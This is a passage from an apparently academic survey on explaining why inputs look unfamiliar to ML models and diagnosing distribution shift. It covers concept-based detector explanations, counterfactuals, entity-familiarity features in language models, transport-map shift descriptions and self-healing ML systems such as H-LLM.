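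In the main example, the classifier has labelled every image "Dolphin", but the detector accepts some and flags others. The method shows each image's concept scores next to the average for ordinary dolphin photographs. An image with scores close to the average passes, and one with very different scores is flagged. The two most important concepts are "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". The method ranks concepts by Shapley value, which is the average rise in completeness when the concept is added to each possible set of the others.

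The second concept is a little worrying because the sea is part of the background, not the dolphin. The system might flag a photo of a dolphin against the sky because of its background, though the concept scores would at least let a user notice that.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier for 50 kinds of animal and on five well-known detectors, using photographs of places and textures as the unfamiliar images. They compared its concepts with those from an earlier method, which were learned only to reproduce the classifier. The earlier concepts preserved about 98% of the classifier's accuracy above chance, but their detection completeness on photographs of places was only 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 for the new concepts. On textures, the earlier concepts scored 0.56 to 0.62 and the new ones about 0.94 to 0.95. Concepts that explain how a classifier recognises animals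 therefore do not necessarily explain why a detector flags an image.

These results show that the concepts carry the information the detector uses, but not that people understand them. The method produces numbered vectors, and a person has to look at the highest-scoring image patches to give each one a name, such as "dolphin-like skin". When the researchers pushed separability too far, completeness fell and the patches for each concept had less in common, so the concepts became harder to name. The researchers did not test the explanations on users.

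The method also needs unfamiliar images to learn from, but distorted copies of the familiar animal photographs worked about as well as a collection of unfamiliar images. For one detector on photographs of places, completeness was 0.940 with the distorted copies and 0.943 with the collection. This suggests that the designer does not have to guess what unfamiliar images will look like, at least when they differ from animals as much as a street or a brick wall does.

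### Comparing an image with a typical case

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) build the explanation into the detector. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), starts from the *relevance* of each concept, meaning how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. Relevance largely filters out concepts that are active but don't affect the answer.

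For each class, PCX collects the relevances from the training images and fits a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to them. The centre of each distribution is a prototype, which represents a typical way the classifier arrives at that class. For instance, flamingos standing in water get a different prototype from flamingos seen at another distance or angle. If ν is the list of relevances for a new image and μ is the nearest prototype, the difference ν − μ shows which concepts the classifier has used more or less than usual.

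Suppose the prototype has relevances of 0.4 for feathers, 0.4 for red colour and 0.2 for water, and a new image has 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The differences are 0, −0.2 and +0.2. Dreyer and colleagues give an example of a flamingo image with this pattern. The explanation is that the flamingo is less red than expected and that there is an unusual amount of water.

PCX flags an image when its concept relevances are improbable under the distributions for the predicted class. The explanation and the flag therefore come from the same numbers, whereas Choi and colleagues have to check that their concepts reproduce someone else's detector. The explanation doesn't match the flag perfectly, because the probability also depends on how much each concept normally varies and which concepts tend to occur together. If red colour hardly varies among flamingos but water varies a lot, missing red contributes more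 to the flag than an equally large difference in water. Dreyer and colleagues note that an explanation can also take this into account.

PCX's explanations seem to come with little loss of detection accuracy, though a person still has to interpret the concepts. On classifiers trained to recognise bird species, PCX had an average AUROC of 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for the best of three standard detectors. On two broader sets of images, one of the standard detectors was slightly better on average.

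### Comparing an image with one the model could handle

Concepts work less well when a problem, such as darkness or noise, affects the whole image. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) therefore explain a classifier's low confidence with a counterfactual, a similar image on which the classifier would be competent. The difference between the two images is supposed to show the problem.

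The competence measure multiplies the classifier's highest class probability by an estimate of the probability that the image is familiar. That estimate comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder has learned only from familiar images, it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly.

The obvious way to make a counterfactual is to adjust the pixels until the competence score is high enough, with a penalty for changing the image too much. On photographs of speed limit signs, this succeeded 98% of the time, but the changes were often invisible or produced strange artefacts. An invisible change can raise the score without removing the darkness or noise that caused the trouble. A better approach adjusts the autoencoder's compressed version z instead. It looks for a new version z′ that minimises

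L(z′) = −ρ(z′) + γ d(z, z′)

where ρ is the competence score of the image reconstructed from z′, d is the distance between the two versions, and γ here sets how much that distance counts. Since the autoencoder can only draw images like those it has learned from, the result tends to look realistic. Dark images become brighter, noise disappears, and astronauts vanish from pictures of a simulated moon.

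Pohland and Tomlin then gave the images to LLaMA 3.2, an openly available model that takes both images and text, and asked it to explain the low confidence in one sentence. They prepared 600 images of the moon and 600 of German speed limit signs, each with one of six known problems, and judged every answer by hand. Given only the original image, the model was right about 19% of the time. Adding a counterfactual raised this to 35–37% for the moon and 29–31% for the signs. The table gives the share of correct explanations for the signs, using counterfactuals from the autoencoder's adjusted version.

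| Cause of low confidence | Image alone | With counterfactual | Image alone, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar sign (20 km/h) | 2% | 0% | 99% |
| Brightness | 4% | 21% | 100% |
| Contrast | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Saturation | 0% | 12% | 100% |
| Noise | 10% | 64% | 100% |
| Pixelation | 98% | 81% | 100% |

The 98% for pixelation probably overstates the model's ability. In the printed examples, it also called a noisy sign and an overexposed sign pixelated, so this may have been its usual answer for signs. The result for the unfamiliar sign is worse than it looks, because the model almost never identified the number as new despite having the information it needed. The prompt listed the seven familiar speed limits, which did not include 20, and the counterfactual had replaced the 2 with a digit from a familiar sign.

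Some of its mistakes were more misleading than a wrong guess. For an oversaturated picture, it gave a nonexistent small blue object in the corner as the reason. In another case, it gave a lack of contrast as the reason when the image had too much.

Pohland and Tomlin then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 3,000 more images from each setting, 500 for each cause, labeled with a standard sentence for that cause, such as "The original image is over-saturated." Accuracy rose to between 96% and 100%, and counterfactuals no longer helped. But the training images had the same six causes as the test images, so fine-tuning may have taught the model to choose among six sentences. The experiment doesn't show what the model would write about a seventh cause, such as a raindrop on the lens, and the vocabulary problem returns in that case.

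A counterfactual also suggests a remedy, though usually one for the input. If the classifier can handle a brighter version of the image, the system could add light or correct the brightness before classifying. Pohland and Tomlin propose this as future work, and they also suggest using the explanation to choose new training data. Without that new data, the classifier stays the same and will have the same trouble with the next dark image.

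That remedy makes sense when the image is a poor record of an ordinary scene, but it can be dangerous when the scene itself is new. All seven familiar speed limits are higher than 20 km/h, so a car that "corrected" the unfamiliar sign would read too high a limit. Correcting the picture of the moon would remove the astronaut. The method produces the counterfactual the same way in every case, so somebody still has to decide whether the image is faulty or the scene is new.

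### Describing defects in words

LLaMA 3.2 is a fairly small model, but larger ones have had similar trouble with photographs of manufactured products. *Towards Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 761 normal and 1,000 defective items with human-checked descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 70% of the items correctly. It sometimes recognised that an item was defective but described the wrong defect. Shown four pieces of macaroni, one with a yellowish spot, it reported that the pieces were cut in half.

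Xu and colleagues also trained a specialist model that directs attention to suspicious parts of the image. It classified 79% of the items correctly and detected defects better than GPT-4o, but it was not clearly better at describing them. When GPT-4 graded the descriptions, the specialist's average score was lower than GPT-4o's (4.26 against 4.84), though GPT-4's grades may be biased towards a closely related model. Two measures of similarity to the reference text put the specialist slightly ahead.

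An explanation is easier to grade when it gives a location than when it is a written sentence. *MMR-AD* (Yao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed models a picture of a normal item and one of an item to inspect, and asked them to draw a box around any defect. On one well-known set of products, GPT-5 judged 78.7% of the items correctly but scored only 41.8% on locating the defects. Even that score used a lenient standard, which counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least a tenth of the area the two covered together.

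GPT-5's score of 78.7% is only about five percentage points higher than that of Qwen-QVQ-Max, which called almost every item defective and was right 73.4% of the time because most of the items were. Many of the models in the study also called normal items defective. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the gap between judging whether an item is defective and locating the defect is large enough that a correct "yes" is weak evidence of a correct reason.

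Training can widen the gap between judging whether there is a defect and locating it. When Yao and colleagues trained their own model, it sometimes put the box in the wrong place and still answered "yes". A reward for correct answers would reinforce this habit, so they subtracted 0.2 points for each defect the model failed to locate. Their finished model, Anomaly-R1, scored 88.8% on judging and 66.3% on locating, up from 75.0% and 8.9% for the model they started with. Without written reasoning in the training data, the scores were 81.3% and 53.5%, so learning to describe the comparison apparently helped the model make it.

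Adding a list of the defects that can occur in each product improved the results slightly further, to 91.0% and 67.7%. However, the same prompt told the model to ignore other minor differences. This is reasonable for a factory with a settled list of faults, but it could lead the model to dismiss a fault nobody has seen before. Multiple-choice tests also supply the vocabulary in advance. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark because its multiple-choice format does not reflect the open-ended questions inspectors ask.

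Part of the problem may be low image resolution. According to *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026), most multimodal models shrink their input before processing it, and reducing an image from 640 to 336 pixels a side can be enough to lose a small defect. The paper also cites earlier work in which general models wrote fluent inspection reports with wrong maintenance codes and nonexistent procedures, so a reader cannot tell from the prose whether the model detected the defect.

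Text in the prompt can also affect the judgement itself. In an example from *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), three models all identified a chip in the rim of a bottle. When the prompt added a false description that denied the chip, two of them changed their answer to "no". The probability that one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, gave to the correct answer fell from 98.8% to 10.7%. This is a single image, but it raises the concern that if one component of a system passes a wrong description to another, the second may stop reporting what is plainly visible.

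### Features for known and unknown names

Language models also receive unfamiliar inputs, often names. Some models contain an internal signal of this unfamiliarity, which researchers can find without asking the model about itself.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of familiarity in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names into known and unknown by whether the model could recall correct facts about them. Certain features became active for known names and others for unknown names, across all four categories.

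The features also influence what the model does. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, the chat version of the model refused to answer questions about names it knew. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. This is stronger evidence than a match between concepts and a detector's scores, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change.

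*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball". For an invented name, Michael Batkin, the refusal features are not suppressed, and the model replies that it doesn't know.

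The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name it recognised, the model named a famous one that he did not write. According to the researchers, recognising the name suppressed the refusal, even though the model lacked the information to answer. In such cases, the features track familiarity with the name, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer.

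An "unknown" feature is more specific than an OOD score because it concerns a particular name, and it sensibly leads the model to decline to answer. But it gives very little information about why the name is unfamiliar. A misspelt name, a person born last year and a fictional character could all activate it, though a misspelling calls for a correction and a recent birth for a search. Whether a model's own statements reflect such internal signals is a separate question, covered with the evidence on models' reports about their own states.

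### Explaining the detector or explaining the world

The main objection to the concept methods is that they explain the detector's decisions, which may be wrong. Choi and colleagues choose concepts that reproduce those decisions, so even a perfect explanation of a false alarm shows only what triggered the alarm. A user who takes it for a description of the scene will be misled.

The methods also describe novelty mainly as a departure from what the classifier has learned. Suppose the classifier labels a submarine "Dolphin" and the detector flags the image. The explanation might be that the image has the usual amount of sea but too little dolphin-like skin. That would be correct, but it would also be correct for a surfboard, a buoy or an oil slick. Someone deciding how to respond needs to know which of these it is, and the classifier has no concept for any of them.

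A multimodal model has words for submarines and oil slicks, but it is usually a separate system from the classifier and receives the image without any information about how the classifier processed it. It might correctly report a submarine when the detector had reacted to the colour of the water. The concept methods are tied to the detector but have a limited vocabulary. Pohland and Tomlin's counterfactuals partly connect a multimodal model's descriptions to the classifier, because the classifier's competence score shapes the second image. However, most of those descriptions were wrong before fine-tuning.

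Exposing a detector's mistake is itself useful, and this is the best reply to the objection. In one case, Choi and colleagues' detector accepted as familiar a photograph of a place that the classifier had labelled "Collie". The explanation was a high score for "furry dog skin", and the picture did contain something furry, so the mistake was understandable. In another case, the classifier labelled a horse "Collie" and the detector flagged the image, although horses were among the 50 animals in the training data. The image's scores for "round brown body" and "brown oval face of horse" were unusual compared with those of ordinary horses. Choi and colleagues suggest adding horses with black and white hair to the training images, a specific change that would not have been clear from the flag alone.

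In one example from Dreyer and colleagues, PCX failed to flag a blurry, unrelated image that a classifier had labelled "Windsor tie". The most relevant concept was blur. Many training images of ties had a low resolution, and the classifier had learned to treat blur as a sign of a tie. The missed detection revealed a fault in the classifier that also affects familiar images.

I find this reply convincing for developers, who can inspect a flag at leisure, compare it with others and collect new images.

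The benefit of such explanations is less convincing for a system that has to act on the flag within seconds, because it cannot tell from a list of unusual concept scores whether to trust the detector. Even for developers, the evidence so far consists of well-chosen examples. Choi and colleagues did not retrain the classifier with the additional horse images, and they leave the use of explanations to improve a detector to future work.

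## Whether the cause of a change determines the right repair

A developer can study a single misjudged photograph of a horse, but many changes, such as the hotel guests' switch to sending their luggage ahead, don't show up in any single case. People who maintain deployed models therefore compare recent data with earlier data. When the two differ, or when accuracy falls, they can retrain the model, adjust its outputs, discard faulty records or leave the model unchanged.

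The second premise of the case for self-explanation is that what is different about a situation determines what the system should change. Data streams are a good test of this premise because statisticians have named several kinds of change in them and matched each to a repair.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let x be a model's input, such as a patient's symptoms, and y the correct label, such as whether the patient has a disease. P(x) describes how common each input is, and P(y|x) how probable each label is once the input is known. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, define three kinds of shift:

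- In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same.
- In *label shift*, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. The disease becomes more or less common, but it produces the same symptoms as before.
- In *concept drift*, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now means something different.

Taken literally, the definition of concept drift also covers most label shifts, because when a disease becomes more common, a patient with its symptoms is more likely to have it. The term is more useful for changes in P(y|x) that are not explained by a change in how common the disease is.

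After label shift, a developer can leave the model as it is and correct its output probabilities for the new label frequencies. After covariate shift, the relation between inputs and labels still holds, but the model may have learned it poorly for inputs that used to be rare. Developers then fine-tune the model or adjust the inputs, for example by making images from a new scanner resemble those from the old one. After concept drift, the model has to learn a new relation from recent labelled cases.

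The wrong repair can be worse than none. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a correction for label shift assumes that nothing else has changed. If the cause is a new scanner, that correction may drastically worsen the model's probabilities.

### One change in the data with three possible causes

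Suppose that 10% of the patients in a model's training data have a disease. A symptom appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of well patients. Out of 1,000 patients, 80 ill and 180 well patients have the symptom, for a total of 260, or 26%. Since 80 of those 260 are ill, the model learns that a patient with the symptom has about a 31% chance of having the disease.

Some months later, 44% of patients have the symptom, and nobody has confirmed any of the new diagnoses yet.

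There may have been an outbreak. If the disease now affects a share p of patients, and the symptom is as common as before among both ill and well patients, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.44, which gives p = 0.4. Of 1,000 patients, 320 ill people and 120 well people have the symptom, so a patient with the symptom has about a 73% chance of having the disease.

Alternatively, a nearby pharmacy may have started sending people with the symptom to the clinic. The mix of patients has changed, but the symptom still indicates the same thing, so the chance stays at 31%.

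The cause could also be pollen season. If the disease still affects 10% of patients but pollen now gives the symptom to 40% of those without the disease, then out of 1,000 patients, 80 with the disease and 360 without it have the symptom. The total is again 440, but each patient with the symptom has only an 18% chance of having the disease.

| Cause | Patients who are ill | Chance of disease with the symptom | Chance without it |
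|---|---|---|---|
| None (training data) | 10% | 31% | 3% |
| Outbreak (label shift) | 40% | 73% | 14% |
| Pharmacy referrals (covariate shift) | 15% | 31% | 3% |
| Pollen (concept drift) | 10% | 18% | 4% |

If the clinic orders a scan whenever the chance of disease exceeds 50%, it should scan everyone with the symptom during an outbreak, but in the other two cases the symptom alone doesn't justify a scan. An outbreak raises the odds of disease sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, so the clinic can correct the model by multiplying its odds for every patient by six, without retraining it. But if the pharmacy is the cause, the corrected model will predict about 320 ill people among the 440 with the symptom, when only about 135 are ill.

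"The symptom has risen from 26% to 44%" correctly and completely describes how the unlabelled data changed, whichever of the three causes is responsible. The second premise therefore fails here if "what is different" refers only to the data, and holds if it also includes the cause, which the clinic cannot infer from the data.

### What further evidence would decide

Confirmed diagnoses are the most direct evidence. If the clinic tests 20 patients with the symptom, it should find about 15 ill after an outbreak, six if the pharmacy is responsible and four in the pollen season. Twenty tests would usually be enough to recognise an outbreak, but reliably distinguishing the pharmacy from pollen as the cause would take many more.

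With a thousand confirmed diagnoses, the clinic could measure the new chance of disease and update the model without knowing the cause of the change. The cause therefore matters most while labels are scarce, which is common because the correct answer often arrives long after the prediction. It also helps determine how long a repair should last, since the pollen will go away but a new referral policy may stay.

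When few labels are available, a monitoring system can add labels from a second model and correct for that model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests this on a model that answers questions about images, where the questions become harder partway through. The extra labels shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate labelling models shortened it further. The alarm shows that the model is doing worse but doesn't identify the cause.

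More detailed inputs can also help identify the cause. Suppose fever occurs in 60% of the ill and 10% of the well, and 15% of patients in the training data had it. An outbreak that raised the share of patients with the disease to 40% would raise the share with fever to 30%. If the share with fever is still 15%, the clinic can rule out an outbreak of the same disease. If it has risen to 30%, the pharmacy could still be responsible, because it might be referring people with fever too. Covariate shift allows any change in P(x), so unlabelled data can rule out label shift but not covariate shift.

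Roschewitz and colleagues apply similar reasoning to medical images. Their method first checks for a shift by comparing both the classifier's outputs and a general description of the images with reference data. If it finds one, it estimates the new prevalence (the share of patients with the disease), assuming the disease looks the same as before. It then resamples the reference images to match that prevalence and compares again. If the difference disappears, the method classifies the shift as a change in prevalence. If a difference in the images remains, it classifies the shift as a change in image characteristics and uses the classifier's outputs to test whether prevalence has changed as well.

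The researchers tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, and report that it distinguishes the causes accurately. The tests also show why both comparisons are necessary. Comparing the classifier's outputs worked best for detecting changes in prevalence, but it detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women among the chest X-rays. With 250 mammogram exams from a different mix of scanners, it detected 25% of the shifts, whereas comparing descriptions from trained image networks detected at least 80%.

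However, the method has no category for concept drift and could not confirm it without labels. In the clinic's case, with only one symptom, it would always find a prevalence that fits, and would attribute symptoms caused by pollen to an outbreak. Images contain much more information than one symptom, so a prevalence is less likely to fit by coincidence, but the conclusion still depends on what kinds of change are plausible.

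Knowing how people collected the data can narrow that down. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) recommends asking whether the image causes the label or the reverse. If editing the image could have changed the label, the image is the cause. A dermatologist's visual rating of a skin lesion passes this test, but a biopsy result does not, because the cancer causes both the biopsy result and the lesion's appearance. The paper also lists facts worth recording, such as how patients were selected and which device took the images. For the clinic, calling the pharmacy might be more informative than any statistical test.

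### Describing how the data moved

Most methods for explaining shifts describe how the new data differ from the old in a form that people can read. They aren't designed to identify the cause, so an operator has to do that and choose the repair.

Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift as a movement. A transport map T takes each point x in the old data to a new position T(x), so that the moved points resemble the new data. Many maps can do this, so the researchers look for one that is readable and moves the points as little as possible. From a set Ω of readable maps, they choose the T that minimises

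E[c(x, T(x))] + λ φ(P_T(x), P_new)

where c is the cost of moving a point, φ measures how far the moved data still are from the new data, and λ sets how much that remaining gap counts. They suggest two sets of readable maps. A k-sparse map changes at most k features, which suits a network in which a few sensors have drifted. A k-cluster map divides the points into k groups and moves each group by a fixed amount.

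Suppose half of a shop's customers spend £20 a week and the other half £60. Later, half spend £30 and half £50. The average is still £40, so the usual practice of comparing averages would miss the change. A two-cluster map fits the shift exactly, with low spenders now spending £10 more and high spenders £10 less. But the data would look the same if the low spenders had jumped to £50 and the high spenders had dropped to £30. The method selects the first account only because it involves smaller changes in spending, and the shop would have to follow individual customers to find out which is true.

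The measure of a map's success is *PercentExplained*, the share of the squared distance between old and new data that the map removes:

PE = 1 − W²(T(P), Q) / W²(P, Q)

P is the old data, Q is the new data, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the least movement needed to turn one dataset into the other. In the shop, the two-cluster map scores 100% and the unchanged average scores 0%.

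A high overall score can hide a bad explanation for part of the population. In *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a cluster map to explain the difference between people with low and high incomes in a census dataset. The map explained 87% of the difference overall but only 73.6% among women. It did this partly by changing the recorded sex of 24.5% of the low earners, which is useless to a policymaker who wants to know how people could earn more. Small changes in the data could also produce quite different explanations. One such change turned "three years younger" into "male instead of female, and six years younger".

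Stein and colleagues therefore choose the map by how well it does for the worst-explained group as well as overall. This raised the score among women to 81.8% and lowered the overall score only to 86.6%. The new map changed education and age instead of sex. It is more useful for that policymaker, but not necessarily a truer account of why the two populations differ. If a clinic starts to see more women, the share of women in its data rises although nobody's sex has changed. A transport map has to present this change in the mix of patients as a change in individual patients.

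For images, a description in words may be easier to use. *GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) compares two sets of pictures of the same kind of object, such as indoor and outdoor cats, and ranks candidate sentences by how well they separate the sets. On one collection, the top-ranked sentence was correct 30% of the time, and the top five included a correct sentence 63% of the time. These are early results, and the candidates came from the collection's own annotations, so a correct sentence was always available. If nobody had annotated the shift, the candidates might not include a correct sentence, which is the vocabulary problem again.

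A description can also focus on the parts of a shift that affect the model. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) calculate how much each feature contributes to each prediction, then train a second classifier to tell old contributions from new ones. If the classifier succeeds, the model is using its inputs differently, and the classifier's weights show which features are involved. In one test, two features became slightly correlated while their individual distributions stayed the same. Checking each feature separately found no change, but the contributions clearly differed. The method also ignores changes in features that the model doesn't use, which fits a definition of novelty relative to a system.

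Even so, the clinic could not tell from any of these descriptions what to do. The model and the unlabelled data are the same whether the cause is an outbreak, the pharmacy or pollen, so any method that uses only them will give the same explanation for all three. Kulinski and Inouye leave the different kinds of shift to future work, and Mougan and colleagues acknowledge theorems showing that nobody can, in general, predict a decline in a model's performance from unlabelled data.

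### Tracing a shift to its source

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording in advance what depends on what, both inside a machine-learning system and in the world around it. Its example is a company that sends promotions to some of the customers it expects to leave. One model estimates each customer's risk of leaving, a business rule decides whom to contact, and another model ranks the possible offers.

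If the rankings of offers suddenly change, an engineer first uses the map to find the responsible subsystem, which might be the data pipeline, a model or the business rule. If they trace the change to the pipeline's record of customer activity, they open a more detailed map of the pipeline to look for a failed job or an error in reading the logs. If the pipeline seems sound, a map of the environment shows what could have changed customers' actual behaviour, such as a service outage.

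At each step, the method looks for the quantity whose *mechanism* (the way it depends on its direct causes) has changed. If activity has fallen and the company has more young customers, but customers of each age are as active as before, the fall comes from the change in age. If activity has fallen while ages are stable, something else has affected it. An algorithm can estimate how much each mechanism contributed to the shift by replacing old mechanisms with new ones in different combinations.

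Identifying the cause of a change is more specific than naming the kind of shift, and the right repair may depend on the cause. For example, an error that undercounts customers' activity changes the relation between recorded activity and customers leaving, so it is concept drift by definition. The standard response to concept drift is to retrain the model, but the right repair here is to fix the error, because a model retrained on the faulty counts would be wrong again once somebody corrected them.

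The method sometimes returns "cannot determine", because the change could come from a hidden fault or from an outside influence missing from the map. Allowing this result is sensible, since an incomplete map could otherwise lead engineers to blame the nearest listed cause. However, Leest and colleagues report no experiments, and their proposal requires companies to track data through every step from collection to decision. There is at least some precedent in medicine. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a pneumonia model that failed at a new hospital, and a causal graph linked the failure to different rules for admitting patients to intensive care.

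### Self-healing machine learning

Rauba and colleagues try to automate the whole process, from detecting a problem to repairing the model. They criticise existing methods as "reason-agnostic" for responding to a fall in accuracy with a fixed action, usually retraining, whatever the cause.

They illustrate the danger with a faulty sensor that corrupts 80% of the labels in a single batch, making them unrelated to the inputs. If there are two equally common labels, a random label will be right half the time, so a perfect model will appear to score only about 60% on that batch (the 20% intact labels plus half of the rest). Retraining the model on the batch would make it worse, so it is better to leave it unchanged.

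A self-healing system has four stages. *Monitoring* rates from 0 to 1 how likely it is that the model has got worse. *Diagnosis* assigns a probability to each possible cause of the decline on a finite list. *Adaptation* uses those probabilities to propose repairs. *Testing* estimates how well the model would do after each one and selects the best.

In an example with a model that predicts diabetes, monitoring gives a value of 0.95. The diagnosis assigns 0.95 to poor data quality, 0.03 to concept drift and 0.02 to overfitting (fitting the training data too closely). The system proposes two repairs. One removes impossible values, such as ages over 200, and retrains the model. The other adds terms for interactions between features. The first does better on new data, so the system applies it.

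The working version, H-LLM, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to diagnose shifts and adapt the model. When a conventional statistical test flags a possible shift, H-LLM gives GPT-4 summary statistics from before and after it, such as averages and extremes, together with the model's accuracy across different ranges of each feature. GPT-4 suggests possible causes and then repairs, which mostly consist of removing suspicious records or training separate models for parts of the data. H-LLM compares these repairs on a *backtesting window*, the labelled data that arrived between the shift and its detection. It keeps the old model if no repair does better, so false alarms do less damage than they would with automatic retraining. The process takes 20 to 40 seconds.

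In the main experiment, the researchers simulated patients with eight features, then changed how those features relate to diabetes and corrupted some of the values at the same time. The table shows the model's accuracy after the change, with corrupted values in three of the eight features.

| Share of values corrupted | No retraining | Best of three standard methods | H-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 77% | 95% |
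| 5% | 44% | 70% | 90% |
| 20% | 46% | 62% | 70% |
| 30% | 48% | 57% | 57% |
| 50% | 49% | 52% | 52% |

H-LLM has a large lead when a few values are corrupted but no lead when many are. This may be because removing bad records leaves too little data to learn from. If half the values in each of three features are corrupted independently, only one record in eight is intact.

The researchers also corrupted five public datasets. With one type of corruption, H-LLM's accuracy on the poker data was 70%, compared with at most 49% for the other methods, but on the airline data the accuracies were much closer, at 56% and 54%.

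A further experiment removed one stage at a time. The full system reached 76%. Without testing it reached 62%, and without diagnosis 52%, the same as with no self-healing. The last result is weaker evidence for diagnosis than it seems, because GPT-4 proposes repairs in response to a list of suspected problems, and removing diagnosis left it with little to work from. A fairer comparison would be with a system that tries every standard repair, including data cleaning, and keeps the one that tests best.

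The main experiment has a similar weakness. In every run, the best strategy was to remove corrupted data, which none of the standard methods in the table could do. A fixed rule that discards impossible values before retraining might have done nearly as well without knowing the cause. The results show that the right repair depends on whether the data are corrupted, but they provide less evidence that a system has to choose among many causes, because the experiment contained essentially one combination of them.

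### A confident diagnosis can be wrong

Rauba and colleagues measure the certainty of a diagnosis by its entropy, which is low when one reason has most of the probability. If ζ(z) is the probability of reason z, the entropy is

H = −Σ ζ(z) ln ζ(z)

For the diabetes example, this gives 0.95 × 0.051 + 0.03 × 3.507 + 0.02 × 3.912, or about 0.23 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). A system with no information about which of the three reasons applied would give each a probability of one third, and the entropy would be ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

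But entropy measures confidence, not correctness. Swapping the probabilities of poor data quality and concept drift leaves the entropy at 0.23 but changes the diagnosis and the repair it leads to.

The researchers prove that the best possible diagnosis has zero entropy. They assume that the system draws one reason according to its probabilities and then picks a repair suited to that reason. Suppose the expected error is 5% after a repair for data quality, 12% after one for concept drift and 10% after one for overfitting. The diagnosis in the example then gives an average error of 0.95 × 5 + 0.03 × 12 + 0.02 × 10 = 5.31%. Certainty about data quality would lower this to 5%, the lowest possible, since an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. A diagnosis that is certain of concept drift also has zero entropy, but it would raise the error to 12%.

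The proof therefore doesn't show that a more certain diagnosis is a better one. Its assumption also excludes repairs that make sense *because* the cause is uncertain. The clinic's best response to the rise in the symptom would be to confirm 20 diagnoses before changing anything, but a system that first chooses either an outbreak or the pharmacy as the cause has no reason to confirm them.

H-LLM's prompts make the problem worse by telling GPT-4 to prefer confident beliefs and to reduce the entropy of its probabilities while being correct. In one printed output, GPT-4 reports being "Extremely Confident" that each of the eight features has contributed to the decline, on evidence as slight as a change in average age from 49.7 to 49.9. These verbal ratings are worthless, because when GPT-4 then has to divide 100% among the features, it gives each 12.5%, a reasonable answer but the same one it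 could give with no evidence.

The diagnoses improved when the corruption was more obvious. In an example with corrupted ages, GPT-4 gave age a probability of 40% and the next most likely feature 20%. Newer language models may do better, but they would still need a way to check their diagnoses. Even the researchers' own check can mislead. When they corrupted every feature, it counted an equal split of probability as a perfect diagnosis, although GPT-4 had no useful evidence.

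### Causes missing from the list

A system that divides 100% among three causes cannot indicate that the true cause is a fourth. If a hospital changes its definition of diabetes and the list contains only data quality, concept drift and overfitting, "concept drift" is the best available answer. That answer is correct but incomplete, because it would apply equally to a change in diet or medication. Symbolic agents that repair a fixed set of numbers in their models have the same difficulty.

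*AURORA* (2025), a design for repairing automatic controllers, assumes that exactly one of three sources is responsible for poor performance. If the simplified model of the machine is still accurate and performance remains poor, it concludes that the controller must be at fault. This inference is valid if the list of sources is complete, but an unlisted fault would also be attributed to the controller.

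Rauba and colleagues admit that it is often impossible to list every possible reason, which is partly why they use a language model. GPT-4 can suggest a reason that no programmer wrote down, but H-LLM may still be unable to make the repair. In the experiments, H-LLM often could not carry out GPT-4's general suggestions, such as adding a feature for the time of year.

### What testing can and cannot catch

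The testing stage best answers both objections because it judges repairs by their results. If GPT-4 confidently misdiagnoses the problem and proposes a harmful change, the old model will do better in the backtesting window and H-LLM will keep it. The system doesn't need a correct diagnosis as long as a good repair is among the candidates. At the clinic, if 15 of 20 patients with confirmed diagnoses were ill, the model with multiplied odds would do better in testing, whatever cause the system had identified for the change.

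Those 20 diagnoses would also have identified the outbreak directly. Testing a repair takes the same labels as finding the cause, so repairs are hardest to test when the cause is hardest to determine. Rauba and colleagues suggest using older labelled data if new labels are late, but data from before the shift cannot show which repair suits the new conditions.

Testing also cannot detect a fault in the labels. Suppose a recording error marks most ill patients as healthy for one week. A model that has learned to answer "healthy" more often will score well on that week's data, so the system will select it. When the error ends, the model will miss ill patients whom the old one would have found. To avoid this, the system would have to diagnose a possible fault in the labels before selecting a model.

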